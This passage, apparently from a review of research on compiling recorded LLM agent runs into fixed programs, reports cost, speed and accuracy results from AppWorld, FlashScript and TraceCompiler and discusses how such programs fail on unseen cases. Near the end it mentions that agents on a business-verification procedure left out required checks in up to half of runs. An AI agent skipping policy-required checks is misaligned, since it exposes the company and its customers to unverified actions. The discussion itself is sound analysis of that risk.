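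They tested three everyday requests in AppWorld, a set of simulated apps: following certain music artists, moving one phone alarm and turning off the rest, and deleting songs from before or after a given year. The results on 30 new cases were:

| | Agent | Compiled program |
|---|---|---|
| Cases solved | 29 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Median cost per run (US cents) | 0.2276 | 0.0023 |
| Median time (seconds) | 46 | 0.6 |
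| Model calls per run | 10.1 | 1.0 |

The program was 98 times cheaper and 76 times faster. Compiling each program took three to five minutes, and the savings covered the cost of compiling after 31 to 50 runs. The song program didn't use a model.

However, every request in the test had the same wording as one in the earlier runs, with only data such as the users, dates and songs changed. With just one earlier run to work from, the compiler treated details of that run as fixed parts of the procedure, so the alarm program solved 4 of 10 cases and the song program 2 of 10. With three runs, both programs solved all 10. García-Carrasco and colleagues point out that a variation missing from the earlier runs would still cause failures, however many runs there were.

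*FlashScript* (2026) reports similar savings on 120 office-data tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5. Its programs were correct and made identical tool calls on every run. They used about 70 times fewer input tokens than an agent that followed written guidance from an earlier run, and took a third of the time. The agent's accuracy fell to 23% when the researchers combined the tasks into longer ones.

A fixed program can't adapt to cases it doesn't cover, so how it responds to them matters. El Yadouni and Li (2026), in *TraceCompiler*, compiled a payment-request task from 34 recorded calls into a program of 11 calls. The program passed 15 of 21 tests on held-out cases. When a case needed a branch that the earlier runs had never taken, the program handed it over. For another task, the compiler did not produce a program because the runs didn't settle the details of an irreversible action. These safeguards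 make compiled programs safer for payments, but a person or an agent still has to deal with the cases they hand over.

Another danger, which these experiments don't test, is that the compiler copies what agents did, which may differ from what the written procedure prescribes. If it had learned from the correct runs on the business-verification procedure, up to half of its examples would have left out the checks, and the program might then leave them out every time. El Yadouni and Li also remove lookups whose results no later step uses, although their system has a separate label for steps that a policy requires. A company should therefore compare the compiled program with the written procedure before using it, which is easier than reading thousands of agent logs.
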